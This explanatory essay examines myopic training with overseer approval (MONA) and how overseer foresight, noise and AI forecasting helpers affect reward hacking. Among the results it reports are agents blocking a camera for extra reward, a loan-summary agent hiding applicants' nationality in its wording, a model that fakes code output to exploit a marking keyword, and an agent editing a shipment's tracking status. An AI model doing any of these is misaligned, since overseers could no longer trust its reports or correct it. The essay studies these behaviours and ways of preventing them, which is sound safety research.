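Camera Dropbox is simple enough for researchers to compute perfect foresight and then degrade it by a known amount. The researchers first found the best policy under the reward they intended, which gave 1 for the first box and −1 for any further box. They calculated how much future reward that policy would earn from each position. They then added a random error to each value, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\varepsilon$, and used the result as the approval. Finally, they varied $M$ from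 1 to the full 50 steps.

With perfect foresight, the agent did the right thing at $M = 1$ and started to hack when $M$ was large. As the noise grew, the agent failed at the task more often at $M = 1$ and needed a longer horizon to perform well, so the shortest horizon that worked well moved closer to those at which hacking began. Even with a lot of noise, some value of $M$ gave strong performance and no hacking.

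Noise is so damaging at $M = 1$ because good and bad moves differ little in value. A move towards the goal leaves the agent two steps better off than a move away from it, which is worth only 0.02. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.9, a level the researchers used, and the errors are independent, the better move gets the higher approval only about 51% of the time. An agent whose horizon reaches the hole is also guided by the real reward of 1. Blocking the camera and pushing in two boxes takes more moves than pushing in one, so a horizon can be long enough to reach the intended reward but too short to reach the hack.

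The size of that gap depends on the hack. When the researchers changed the grid so that blocking the camera took more boxes, the agent could safely look further ahead. A developer who doesn't know what the hack is can't know the gap's size either, and has to use a low estimate.

An agent given no approval at all needed a longer horizon to solve the task. But it avoided hacking better than an agent given very noisy approval, so a bad forecast was less safe than no forecast.

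### Random errors and blind spots

The errors in this experiment averaged zero and were unrelated to the camera, much like the noise in the BIN model. An overseer who has never heard of the strike ballot makes a different kind of error, one that always favours the northern port.

Suppose one overseer knows about the ballot but makes independent errors of 10,000 dollars (one standard deviation) in each estimate of a route's cost. The southern port is 5,400 dollars cheaper on average, and this overseer ranks the ports wrongly in about 35% of comparisons. Over 100 comparisons, the typical error in the average estimated difference falls to about 1,400 dollars, so an agent that learns from all of them will probably learn to choose the southern port. The overseer who hasn't heard of the ballot estimates that the northern port is 6,000 dollars cheaper in every comparison, so more training reinforces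 the agent's mistake.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026) puts the difference in general terms for training in which a program marks answers right or wrong. If the program accepts a wrong answer with probability $\rho^+$ and rejects a right one with probability $\rho^-$, whatever else the answer contains, then right answers out-earn wrong ones on average by

$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

With both error rates at 20%, $J$ is 0.6, so the signal is weaker but still points in the right direction. A model can learn to trigger errors that depend on what it writes, but not random errors.

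Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained two language models with a marking program they had corrupted in different ways.

| Error in the marking | Effect on true performance |
|---|---|
| Random, at moderate rates | Slower learning, similar final result |
| Rejects right answers in one common format | Slower learning, similar final result |
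| Accepts answers that are nearly right | Levels off too low |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | Levels off too low |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | Falls to almost zero |

The models did more than insert the keyword. The one rewarded for "python" began to write code instead of doing arithmetic, and it made up the code's output. The initial error rate did not predict the damage, since performance could collapse even when the program at first accepted very few wrong answers. Egashira and colleagues planted these errors themselves. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) looks for persistent errors of the same kind in a set of programming tests already in use.

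MONA gives each action one score, much as these experiments do with each answer, and training reinforces whatever scores well. The comparison is imperfect because marking a finished sum doesn't require forecasting. An overseer who consistently underrates a good action is like the program that rejected one format. The models lost little there because they could write the same answer another way, but an agent with only one good option would learn to avoid it. Overrating a bad action is more dangerous, because training steers the agent towards it.

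MONA's experiments did include one consistent blind spot, since the model that scored the tests gave no credit for coverage. The MONA agent did not exploit this, because ten copies of an easy test earned no more approval than ten varied ones. Such a blind spot leaves the overseer indifferent, and it does little harm unless something else in the reward favours the bad option. In the shipping case, the reward does favour the bad option, because the northern route is 6,000 dollars cheaper.

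A worse case would be an overseer in Camera Dropbox who overrated every position on the way to blocking the camera. Even an agent with $M = 1$ could then follow the approval to the hack, one move at a time. A longer horizon helped the agent when the noise was random, but it would not help here, because the real reward also favours the hack. Farquhar and colleagues did not test such an overseer, so their finding that inaccurate foresight can still work applies to scattered errors and to indifference.

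### Approval from a played-out episode

An obvious way to improve foresight is to let the task run and see what happens. Farquhar and colleagues tried this with loan decisions. A separate model, kept fixed during training, read each summary and made the decision. They then used the reward for that decision as the approval for the summary.

Hacking returned when the agent learned to write summaries that swayed the other model according to nationality. Changing the nationality in an application again changed the decisions. MONA stops an agent from cooperating with its own later steps, but here the agent only had to influence a model that responded in fixed ways.

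The agent given ordinary training seems to have begun with the same trick. Early on, its summaries worked almost as well when an untrained model made the decisions. Later, the agent made better decisions than the untrained model, which suggests that it had learned to read signals in its summaries that the untrained model missed.

The played-out approval predicted the measured reward very well, but it predicted poorly whether the lender was making decisions in the intended way. An overseer who gets better only at predicting the measured reward will therefore approve more hacks.

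### Approval that a program has learned

No real overseer has the perfect foresight assumed in the ideal Camera Dropbox experiment, and a person can't score millions of actions. In March 2026 Heath replaced the ideal approval with a learned one. One simple statistical model estimated the chance that an action was part of intended behaviour, and another estimated the chance that it was part of a hack. The approval was the difference between the two estimates.

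None of the agents trained this way learned to hack, but the best one behaved as intended in only 11.9% of episodes, compared with 99.9% with ideal approval. Its average true return was −0.363, not far above the −0.5 of an agent that uses all 50 moves and achieves nothing.

The comparison is uneven because the best agent trained for 1,536 steps, while the runs with ideal approval took about a million. Most settings had only one run, so luck could have affected the figures. Heath also points out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack, and that the approval may have been too weak to teach anything. Longer training might produce a competent agent or a hacking one.

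The learned approval also had help that a real overseer might not have. One of its two models learned to recognise hacks from examples, which requires somebody to know what the hack looks like, whereas MONA's main attraction is that the overseer doesn't need to know this.

### Choosing the size of a step

Developers can also change the length of a step, which is how much the agent does before the overseer judges it. Farquhar and colleagues note that most tasks have a natural unit, such as one turn of a conversation or one request to a website. Lengthening the step has much the same effect as lengthening the horizon.

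Even a natural step can be too large to prevent cheating. In the programming environment, the model could cheat in its second step alone by writing a program that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. A small penalty for long programs removed the incentive to do this, but the developers had to think of adding it.

### A worse model favours a shorter horizon

In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) found that poor foresight calls for a shorter horizon, the opposite of what the noise experiment seems to show. They studied a planner that estimates from limited data where each action leads, then plans as though the estimates were exact. They judged its results over a long horizon, set by a discount factor of $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$, but let it plan with a smaller discount factor $\gamma$, so that it looked about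 $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps ahead.

They proved that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the loss compared with perfect planning is no more than

$$\frac{\gamma_{\text{eval}} - \gamma}{(1-\gamma_{\text{eval}})(1-\gamma)}\,R_{\max} \;+\; \frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\ln\frac{2\,|S|\,|A|\,|\Pi_\gamma|}{\delta}}$$

Here $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward for one step, $n$ is the number of times the planner has observed each action in each state, and $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. $|\Pi_\gamma|$ is the number of policies that could be best in some possible world when the planner uses $\gamma$. The first term is the loss from ignoring distant rewards, and it falls to zero as $\gamma$ rises to $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$. The second is the loss from errors in the model. It shrinks as data accumulate but rises with $\gamma$, because a planner that looks further ahead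 uses the faulty estimates more often and has more policies that it could wrongly choose.

The formula shows the trade-off but is too loose to set a horizon. With $\gamma_{\text{eval}} = 0.99$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the first term alone is $90\,R_{\max}$, and no planner can lose more than $100\,R_{\max}$. The experiments are more convincing. In 1,000 random worlds with ten states and two actions, planners learned from 5 to 50 short samples of experience. The best $\gamma$ averaged below 0.65, which corresponds to planning less than three steps ahead instead of 100, and it rose with the amount of data. Jiang and colleagues also tested a program that had an accurate simulator but too little time to use it fully, and its best search depth likewise increased with the number of simulated runs.

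The two results differ because the longer horizon brings in different information. In Camera Dropbox, it replaced noisy approval with the environment's real rewards. For Jiang's planner, it meant relying on a faulty model further into the future. Overseers who forecast from memory and the trade press also rely on a faulty model, and would often do better to judge actions by nearer consequences, which they can predict more accurately.

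Actions in these random worlds had uncertain results, but a planner that knew the exact odds would still do best with the full horizon. A shorter horizon is better only when the planner's estimates of the odds are wrong. Badly estimated odds of a strike therefore shorten the overseer's best horizon, but a known 3% rate of storms does not.

One-step accuracy is not a complete guide either. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compared three models of a simple navigation task and found that the one with the best one-step accuracy was the worst for long plans. Three models on one task is limited evidence, but it is a reason not to grade an overseer only on consequences that arrive quickly.

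### Judging afresh after each step

A short forecasting horizon matters less when somebody checks the current state before the next action. *HaM-World* (2026) describes a planner that observes the real state and replans after every step, so it never needs an accurate forecast 20 steps ahead. On four control tasks, its best horizon was between 6 and 14 steps. Extending the horizon to 20 steps reduced performance on three of the tasks by 9% to 86%, compared with the planner's usual six-step horizon.

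The freight agent can benefit in the same way. Suppose the overseer who knows nothing of the ballot approves the northern port on day 0. The union announces the result on day 9, the day before the ship sails, when moving the container to the southern route costs 2,000 dollars. The agent must then propose either keeping the booking or moving it, and the strike has already been widely reported.

There is a 60% chance of no strike, in which case the northern route costs 40,900 dollars on average, including the risk of storms. Otherwise the manufacturer pays 47,500 for the southern route and 2,000 for the change. The expected cost is

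$$0.6 \times 40{,}900 + 0.4 \times 49{,}500 = 44{,}340$$

The well-informed overseer in the first section had to commit on day 0 and could do no better than 47,500, so a second look was worth more than knowing about the ballot in advance.

This doesn't break MONA's rule against judging by results, because the news affects only the score for the action on day 9. But the method works only if the news arrives while the manufacturer can still change course.

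### Ngo's objections

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher whose 2020 critique Farquhar and colleagues cite, doubts that myopic training is worth the extra work for the overseer, who must predict every mechanism the agent is supposed to use, when an ordinary overseer need only recognise a good result. Ngo thinks training AlphaGo this way would have delayed it by years or decades.

Ngo also argues that myopic training doesn't prevent long-term planning. Take any approval function $r_A(s,a)$ and define a reward

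$$R(s,a,s') = r_A(s,a) - \gamma \max_{a'} r_A(s',a')$$

where $s'$ is the next state. An agent that maximises the discounted sum of $R$ will value each action at exactly $r_A$, so ordinary training on $R$ and myopic training on $r_A$ favour the same behaviour. If planning helps the first agent find valuable actions, it helps the second find approved ones.

MONA's experiments don't refute Ngo's argument, because they compare the two kinds of training on the same scores, while the argument converts the scores first. They do show that the choice of training matters for the rewards a developer is likely to write down. Supporters of myopic training add that the conversion has little point, since the agent must again trace distant rewards to earlier actions, a problem the approval had already solved.

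Ngo's third objection concerns manipulation. An agent that writes a novel one paragraph at a time might plan a book full of propaganda for AI. To score the first paragraph, the overseer has to imagine the rest of the book, and may be swayed by the propaganda it imagines. If the overseer's forecasts are too vague for the propaganda to sway it, Ngo argues, they are probably also too vague to train a capable agent. An overseer of a rocket project, for example, would have to predict months in advance which bolts the rocket will need.

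The rocket example assumes that the overseer must get all the details right at the start. An overseer who judges each step as it comes can leave the choice of bolts until the design is settled. This weakens the dilemma when the agent can revise its work as it goes, but not when early choices fix everything that follows. Supporters of training on approval also reply that the overseer can be more capable than the agent if it has more time or help from several models, and that small errors in approval are less likely to reward a catastrophe than small errors in a long-run reward.

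### Good strategies that surprise the overseer

Farquhar and colleagues accept much of the first objection. A MONA agent will almost by definition earn less measured reward than an ordinary agent, and the less its overseer can foresee, the more good but surprising strategies, like Move 37, it will miss. They see this as a trade-off between the chance of brilliant surprises and the strength of the evidence that the agent's actions are safe.

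For the systems of early 2025, they thought better monitoring was usually the wiser choice, because the possible harm was limited and developers could still find and fix most hacks. They made an exception for developers who cannot tolerate even rare disguised failures and do not trust their monitor to catch them. They also warned that ordinary training against a weak monitor can select for misconduct that the monitor misses, much as a weak antibiotic selects for resistant bacteria.

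## Whether AI assistance lets an overseer see further ahead

An overseer who forecasts badly can ask a better forecaster for help, and that forecaster could now be an AI. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the best AI forecasters were not significantly behind professionals that summer.

No helper can foresee the storm on day 21 if it lies beyond the intrinsic limit, but one that reads the trade press can find out about the strike ballot. An overseer who hears of the ballot will choose the southern port, which is 5,400 dollars cheaper on average. To save that money, the overseer has to ask the right question and have good reason to believe the answer.

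### Six ways to produce an approval

Farquhar and colleagues list six ways for an overseer to arrive at an approval. The table shows them roughly from safest to least safe, as applied to the northern booking.

| Source of the approval | In the shipping case | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The overseer predicts how they would finish the task themselves | Would this booking help if the overseer arranged everything after it? | Rules out plans that the overseer could not carry out |
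| The overseer predicts how useful the action is if the agent carries on | Is this a good booking, given that the agent will arrange the rest? | Limited by the overseer's foresight |
| A stronger predictor makes the forecast | The overseer opens a prediction market or commissions a research team | The predictor may leave out what the overseer most needs to know |
| The overseer finishes the task, usually in a simulator | The overseer arranges the simulated lorry and delivery | The agent may nudge the overseer into completing a hack |
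| The agent finishes the task in a simulator | The agent handles the whole simulated voyage | Nearly the same incentives as ordinary reinforcement learning |
| The agent finishes the task in the real world | The overseer waits 24 days and adds up the rewards | Identical to ordinary reinforcement learning |

Methods further down the table base approval more on results, so the agent can earn more measured reward but may do so in ways nobody understands. Farquhar and colleagues expect the second method to be right in many cases, because people can often judge a plan they could not have devised or carried out. They used it in their main experiments with language models and left a realistic comparison of all six methods to later work.

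An overseer who can't foresee enough alone, and doesn't want to bring results back into training, is left with the stronger predictor.

### Accurate forecasts of unwanted behaviour

When a stronger predictor supplies the approval, MONA limits the agent to plans the predictor understands, and these plans may go well beyond what the overseer understands. The overseer then has a principal-agent problem with the predictor.

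Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this problem with their loan experiment, in which an agent can hide an applicant's nationality in the wording of a summary. Suppose the overseer opens a market on the agent's reward. Traders might notice the hidden signal and correctly bet that the agent will score well, but they earn nothing extra by mentioning that the lender would object. The overseer sees a high price and approves the summary, which trains the agent to keep hiding the signal.

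The same thing could happen with the freight forwarders. Suppose the overseer asks a helper how likely each forwarder is to show the shipment as "delivered" by the due date. The helper gives an ordinary forwarder 95%. It gives the forwarder with the editable tracking system 99%, because it expects the agent to change the status if the ship is late. Both forecasts are accurate. A helper that didn't foresee the change and gave both forwarders 95% would have done less harm, because its forecasts wouldn't have favored the forwarder with the editable system.

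The overseer could instead ask whether the parts will be in the warehouse, and settle the question with a worker's count. The forecast would then no longer be higher just because the tracking system can be edited. If the helper is a market, it can pay its traders according to the count without breaking MONA's ban on using results, because the overseer fixes the agent's score on day 0. But an overseer who thinks of this wording probably already suspects the tracking system. An overseer who doesn't suspect it can ask the helper what chain of events the forecast is based on, and whether the manufacturer would object to any of those events. This works only if the helper answers candidly.

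### What follows if the agent does this?

Participants in most forecasting contests predict whether something will happen, but an overseer needs to predict what will happen if the agent takes a particular action. Alexander lists such conditional forecasts first among the remaining challenges for AI forecasters, and gives the example of how a Democratic election victory would affect the chances of a stock market crash.

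The word "if" can mean two things here. The conditional probability $P(Y \mid X)$ is how often $Y$ happens when $X$ happens. The causal, or interventional, probability $P(Y \mid \mathrm{do}(X))$ is how often $Y$ would happen if somebody intervened to make $X$ happen. The two probabilities can differ when a third factor, called a *confounder*, influences both $X$ and $Y$.

Suppose the manufacturer has sometimes paid for priority unloading, mostly at congested ports. Its records of 200 voyages show how many shipments were late:

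| | With priority unloading | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Congested ports | 32 of 80 (40%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| Clear ports | 1 of 20 (5%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| All ports | 33 of 100 (33%) | 20 of 100 (20%) |

Shipments with priority unloading were late less often at both kinds of port but more often overall, because most of them went to congested ports. A helper who forecasts from the bottom row would correctly predict which shipments tend to be late, but an overseer who mistook the same figures for the effect of priority unloading would stop approving it.

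If congestion ($z$) is the only confounder, the causal probability is

$$P(Y \mid \mathrm{do}(X)) = \sum_z P(Y \mid X, z)\,P(z)$$

This correction weights each kind of port by its share of all voyages, which here is one half. The chance of delay is then 22.5% with priority unloading and 35% without it, so paying for it lowers the risk by 12.5 percentage points, whereas the bottom row suggests it raises the risk by 13. The correction is possible only if someone recorded the congestion.

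A prediction market can mislead an overseer in the same way. Suppose traders bet on whether the shipment will be late if the overseer approves the northern booking, and get their money back if the overseer rejects it. If traders think the overseer will approve only after hearing privately that the dispute is over, they will bet on a low chance of delay. An overseer who has heard nothing and approves because of the low price has misread it, since the price reflects the traders' belief that approval would mean the dispute is over.

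The agent's request is a different matter, because it is evidence of what the agent knows, as in the case of Alice and the agent with a map. The forecast that the overseer needs is therefore

$$P(\text{late} \mid \text{the agent proposed this},\ \mathrm{do}(\text{approve}))$$

AI systems have some ability to make causal forecasts. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) tested AI forecasts of treatment effects, meaning the difference that an intervention makes to an outcome. The forecasts were substantially more accurate than predicting no effect or the average effect found in other papers, but these baselines are easy to beat. Treatment effects are also usually averages over many people, while an overseer has to judge a single action, such as one booking.

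### Scoring "what if" questions in a game

When someone forecasts what would happen both with and without a given change, only one of the forecasts can be scored in the real world, because only one of the two cases happens. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) avoids this problem by using Freeciv, an open-source strategy game in which civilisations found cities, collect taxes, develop technology and fight one another.

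Lee and colleagues let the computer play 11 games and stopped each at turn 60. The forecaster receives a report on the game so far, with tables and maps, and answers questions about turns 90 to 270, at 30-turn intervals. In one game, a civilisation called Komi has 19 cities at turn 60, and the forecaster has to predict whether it will have more than 25 at turn 240. Lee and colleagues then reveal what happened in the rest of the game. The set has 4,655 yes-or-no questions and 2,310 with numerical answers.

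For a quantity, the forecaster gives five percentiles. The 90th percentile, for example, is a value that the forecaster thinks the outcome has a 90% chance of staying below. Lee and colleagues score these answers with the *continuous ranked probability score*:

$$\text{CRPS} = \int \left(F(z) - \mathbf{1}[z \ge y]\right)^2 dz$$

Here $y$ is the outcome, $F(z)$ is the forecast probability that $y$ will be at most $z$, and $\mathbf{1}[z \ge y]$ is 1 if $y$ is at most $z$ and 0 otherwise. The result is the Brier score for the question "Will $y$ be at most $z$?", added up over every possible $z$. Lower scores are better.

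Forecasts got worse with lead time. Across nine models from 2025, the average Brier score rose from 0.205 at turn 90 to 0.287 at turn 210, then fell to 0.264 at turn 270. The average CRPS, adjusted for the scale of each quantity, rose almost fivefold between turns 90 and 270. The models made almost no mistakes about facts stated in the reports, so misreading does not explain why their forecasts got worse.

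At least part of the models' error at turns 210 and 270 was avoidable, because they would have done better by saying 50% every time, which scores 0.25. The rise in error therefore does not by itself show that they were approaching the intrinsic limit. In a small pilot, ten people did no better than a forecaster who assigned equal probability to each possible range.

To test causal forecasts, Lee and colleagues copied a saved game, changed one thing and let the altered game run. In some tests they switched a civilisation's government to a republic, and in others they added 500 gold to its treasury. They compared each model's ordinary forecast with one it made when given the change, and checked both against what happened in the altered game. All nine models' forecasts were closer on average when the input included the change, by 0.029 to 0.057 for the republic and 0.013 to 0.062 for the gold.

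A control test with Claude Opus 4.5 checked whether the wording alone had an effect. An "if" clause that changed nothing left the model's Brier score almost the same (0.165 against 0.169), while the clause about the republic raised it to 0.360, so the model was responding to the clause's content. A score of 0.360 is far worse than the score from always forecasting 50%. It is still compatible with a gain if the altered game was hard to forecast and the ordinary forecast would have done even worse there. Lee and colleagues describe these tests as demonstrations, not yet a full benchmark of causal forecasting.

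They do not replay each state often enough to measure the irreducible spread in outcomes. Each question is resolved from a single continuation of the game, and they leave repeated runs from the same start, with different random numbers, to future work. Without repeats, a difference between two paired games may come from the change of government or from luck. Two runs from every start would be enough to estimate the spread for the whole set, but the estimate would apply only to Freeciv, not to ports.

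### More capable models and fast growth

Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) found a case in which a more capable helper may be a worse one. *Is Capability a Liability?* compared 28 models' CRPS on the Freeciv questions with their scores on a general index of AI capability. At turn 90, more capable models tended to give better forecasts, with a rank correlation of 0.67. By turn 270, they tended to give worse ones, with a correlation of −0.42.

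They traced the reversal to quantities that grow at an increasing rate and may then suddenly stop growing or fall. To isolate the cause, they simulated 50 epidemics in which cases grew exponentially until a public-health measure cut transmission. More capable models did worse on these epidemics, but they did better when the simulated growth was linear and ended in the same kind of crash. The table shows these results and those from the tests on real data, with negative figures where more capable models did worse.

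| Data | Correlation of capability with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Simulated epidemics | −0.62 |
| Simulated linear growth with a crash | +0.61 |
| COVID-19 cases in 60 countries | −0.54 |
| House prices in 19 US metropolitan areas, 3 years ahead | −0.67 |
| Consumer prices in 12 hyperinflations | −0.59 |
| Measles in US states, 1928–1962, 20 weeks ahead | −0.41 |
| Recent US influenza seasons | +0.14 (not significant) |

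The more capable models recognised the growth and extended it further, which raised the 90th percentiles of their forecasts but hardly changed the 10th. When forecasting prices in Brazil in the 1980s, for example, Claude Opus 4.6 noted that a currency reform might end the inflation but still followed the trend, and its median forecasts were about seven million times too high. Telling the models what the numbers represented reversed the effect for COVID-19 but made no difference for hyperinflation.

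Whether these forecasts count as worse depends on the score. Suppose two forecasters both give a 95% chance of more than 50 cases, but one puts the 90th percentile at 200 cases and the other at 10,000. If 100 cases occur, both get the same Brier score on whether there would be more than 50. The usual penalty for a 90th percentile that is too high is a tenth of the excess, which is 10 for the first forecaster and 990 for the second. When Merrill and colleagues converted the models' Freeciv forecasts into yes-or-no forecasts, the more capable models did better, with a correlation of 0.50 on the four kinds of quantity most likely to fall. An overseer may therefore get a good forecast of whether a cost will exceed the budget from a model that would give a terrible estimate of how much money to hold in reserve.

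On average, about 79% of measles outcomes 16 weeks ahead exceeded the models' 90th percentiles, when only 10% should have. Raising those percentiles often moved them in the right direction, and the more capable models' percentiles were better calibrated. Those models still scored worse on CRPS because some of their overestimates were enormous.

Merrill and colleagues chose the COVID-19, housing and hyperinflation data because the trends had broken, so these tests can't show how often the problem arises in practice. The measles data, by contrast, cover every usable season before the vaccine. The newest model tested was Claude Opus 4.6, and later models may behave differently. The Freeciv result is still a reason for caution in choosing a helper, because an overseer who picked the models with the best record at turn 90 would have tended to get worse forecasts for turn 270. Real overseers also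 have far more short-range results than long-range ones by which to judge models.

### People with an AI forecaster beside them

A good AI assistant improves an overseer's approvals only if the overseer uses it well. Schoenegger, Park and colleagues tested this in *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024) by asking 991 people to forecast six quantities, such as the number of migrants who would reach Europe by sea in December 2023. Some could consult GPT-4-Turbo, which was told to reason like a superforecaster. Others could consult the same model told to be overconfident and neglect base rates. A control group had an older, weaker chatbot that gave no forecasts.

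Participants using the good assistant had an average error 24% lower than the control group's, and those using the biased assistant had one 28% lower. The difference between the two was not significant, even though the biased assistant's own forecasts were much worse than the good one's. When asked directly about the migrants, the biased assistant gave a figure nearly six times too high, while the good assistant's was about 20% too high. One question, on the computing power of the Bitcoin network, had confused many participants. With that question excluded, the good assistant cut errors by 41% and the biased one by 29%, but the researchers decided on that analysis after seeing the data.

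Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that discussing numbers with a capable model helps people deliberate, regardless of how accurate the model's own forecasts are. If so, an overseer's forecasts improving with AI help is weak evidence that the AI itself forecasts well. The study also had no group without AI, so it can't show that a biased assistant is better than none.

Results varied much more in a smaller, more recent pilot study, *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026). People answered questions from Polymarket with or without one of four language models, and Ming grouped those who had a model by how they had used it.

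| Forecasters | Number of people | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 35 | 0.147 |
| People who mostly adopted the AI's answer | 24 | 0.104 |
| People who used the AI to check their own guess | 9 | 0.317 |
| People who reasoned back and forth with the AI | 9 | 0.038 |
| The four AI models without people (average) | – | 0.055 |
| Market price | – | 0.035 |

The 42 people with AI averaged about 0.136, hardly better than those without it and far worse than the models alone. Those who used the AI to check a guess did worse than if they had forecast 50% every time. Ming's notes suggest that they used it to support their own reasoning instead of challenging it. An overseer does the same when they already like the northern booking and ask an AI to confirm that it is sensible.

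Something other than how people used the AI may explain these differences. Nobody assigned participants a style of use, and those who reasoned back and forth with the AI also scored much higher on curiosity and intellectual humility. The groups are very small, and participants worked in teams of three, so their forecasts were not independent.

The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Human learning is an underestimated factor in the success of human–AI teams* describes the usual finding that human–AI teams do worse on average than the better of the human or the AI alone. A reanalysis led by the institute's researchers suggests that this finding was too pessimistic. However, an overseer whose shipments take 24 days would learn slowly.

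### When the helper makes the same mistakes

Even a perfectly rational overseer may be unable to benefit from a helper of unknown quality. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, look for a way to combine a person's estimate with an AI's that is certain to improve on the person's alone. If the two sets of errors are unrelated or tend to offset each other, the person can safely give some weight to any AI that is known to be informative. If they tend to err in the same direction, a safe rule exists only when

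$$\gamma < \delta\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(H \mid \theta)}{\mathrm{Var}(H)}$$

$\theta$ is the true value, and $H$ is the person's estimate, scaled so that it needs no further correction. $\delta$ is the smallest covariance between the AI's estimate and the truth that the person can count on, and $\gamma$ is the largest covariance that the person's and the AI's errors might have. The fraction is the share of the variation in the person's estimates that is error. If that share is a quarter, $\delta$ must be more than four times $\gamma$. If the errors might overlap more, the condition holds only if the AI's estimates track the truth more closely or the person's estimates contain a larger share of error.

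Byun and Wilder compared GPT-5 models with people on ForecastBench and found a correlation of 0.96 between their errors. The safe combination of model and human forecasts was no more accurate than the people's forecasts after statistical correction. Prompting the model to reason as a contrarian lowered the correlation to 0.50, but reduced the error of the combined forecasts only from 0.154 to 0.153. On forecasts of 43 social science experiments, the same prompt made the correlation negative and reduced the combined error by about 6%.

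Forecasters who both state the true probability make the same errors, so a high correlation doesn't always indicate shared blind spots. The lack of improvement is more informative, but it applies to a deliberately cautious rule. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) cites another experiment, by Abels and Lenaerts, in which mixed groups of people and models did outperform groups of only people or only models.

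### Reasons that an overseer can check

One strike forecast shows what a better AI assistant can add. *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz et al., 2026) tested AI forecasters on 1,417 questions from October 2025, giving them a frozen collection of web pages for research. One question was whether Nigeria's university lecturers would hold a nationwide strike of at least seven days by the end of the year. No such strike took place. An agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 had put the probability at 72%, and at 75% on a second run, while a stronger system that the researchers had built at the forecasting company FutureSearch had put it at 30%.

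One outcome can't show which forecast was better, especially since the researchers found this case by looking through forecasts that had turned out badly. The reasons behind the forecasts are better evidence. The Opus agent relied on the union president's warning that there would be "no going back", but the union said at the same press conference that it had yet to meet to decide when an indefinite strike would begin. The stronger system's reasoning included the progress negotiators had made on five of the seven demands. An overseer could have checked both the undecided strike date and the progress in negotiations that day.

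Over the whole set, the stronger system's Brier score was 0.119, compared with 0.130 for the Opus agent, so about 8% of the agent's error was avoidable. Their written reasons differed most in how often they prominently discussed why the forecast might be wrong. The stronger system did this in 38% of cases and the Opus agent in under 10%. An overseer can ask any helper to list reasons a forecast might be wrong, such as "the dockworkers might strike."

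An overseer can't learn how close an AI assistant's forecasts are to the intrinsic limit by running the assistant repeatedly. Liptay and colleagues ran the Opus agent eight times on each of 200 difficult questions, and on 89 of them all eight forecasts were on the wrong side of 50%. They could not tell whether the agent had lacked information, whether it had reasoned badly, or whether the outcome really was unlikely.

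Another way to get reasons is through debate, in which two helpers defend different answers before a judge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports a discouraging result for developers who want a weaker but trusted model to stand in for the human overseer. The sessions lasted three rounds, so they are only indirect evidence about judging an agent's work over weeks. In the shipping case, a helper arguing against the northern port would have a reason to bring up the ballot, and one arguing against the forwarder would have a reason to mention the editable tracking system.

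An AI assistant's evidence can be useful even when its verdict isn't. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) describes a system that sends human raters the claims an AI is less confident about and gives them an AI fact-checker. The fact-checker was significantly less accurate than the raters on those claims, but it supplied search results and verified quotations that they could judge for themselves.

Overseers can't always check a helper's reasons. A helper that has found an article about a strike ballot can pass it on for the overseer to read. But if the helper forecasts strikes by combining thousands of weak signals, the overseer has to trust its record, and when two forecasters differ by ten points, it can take hundreds of bookings to tell which is more accurate.
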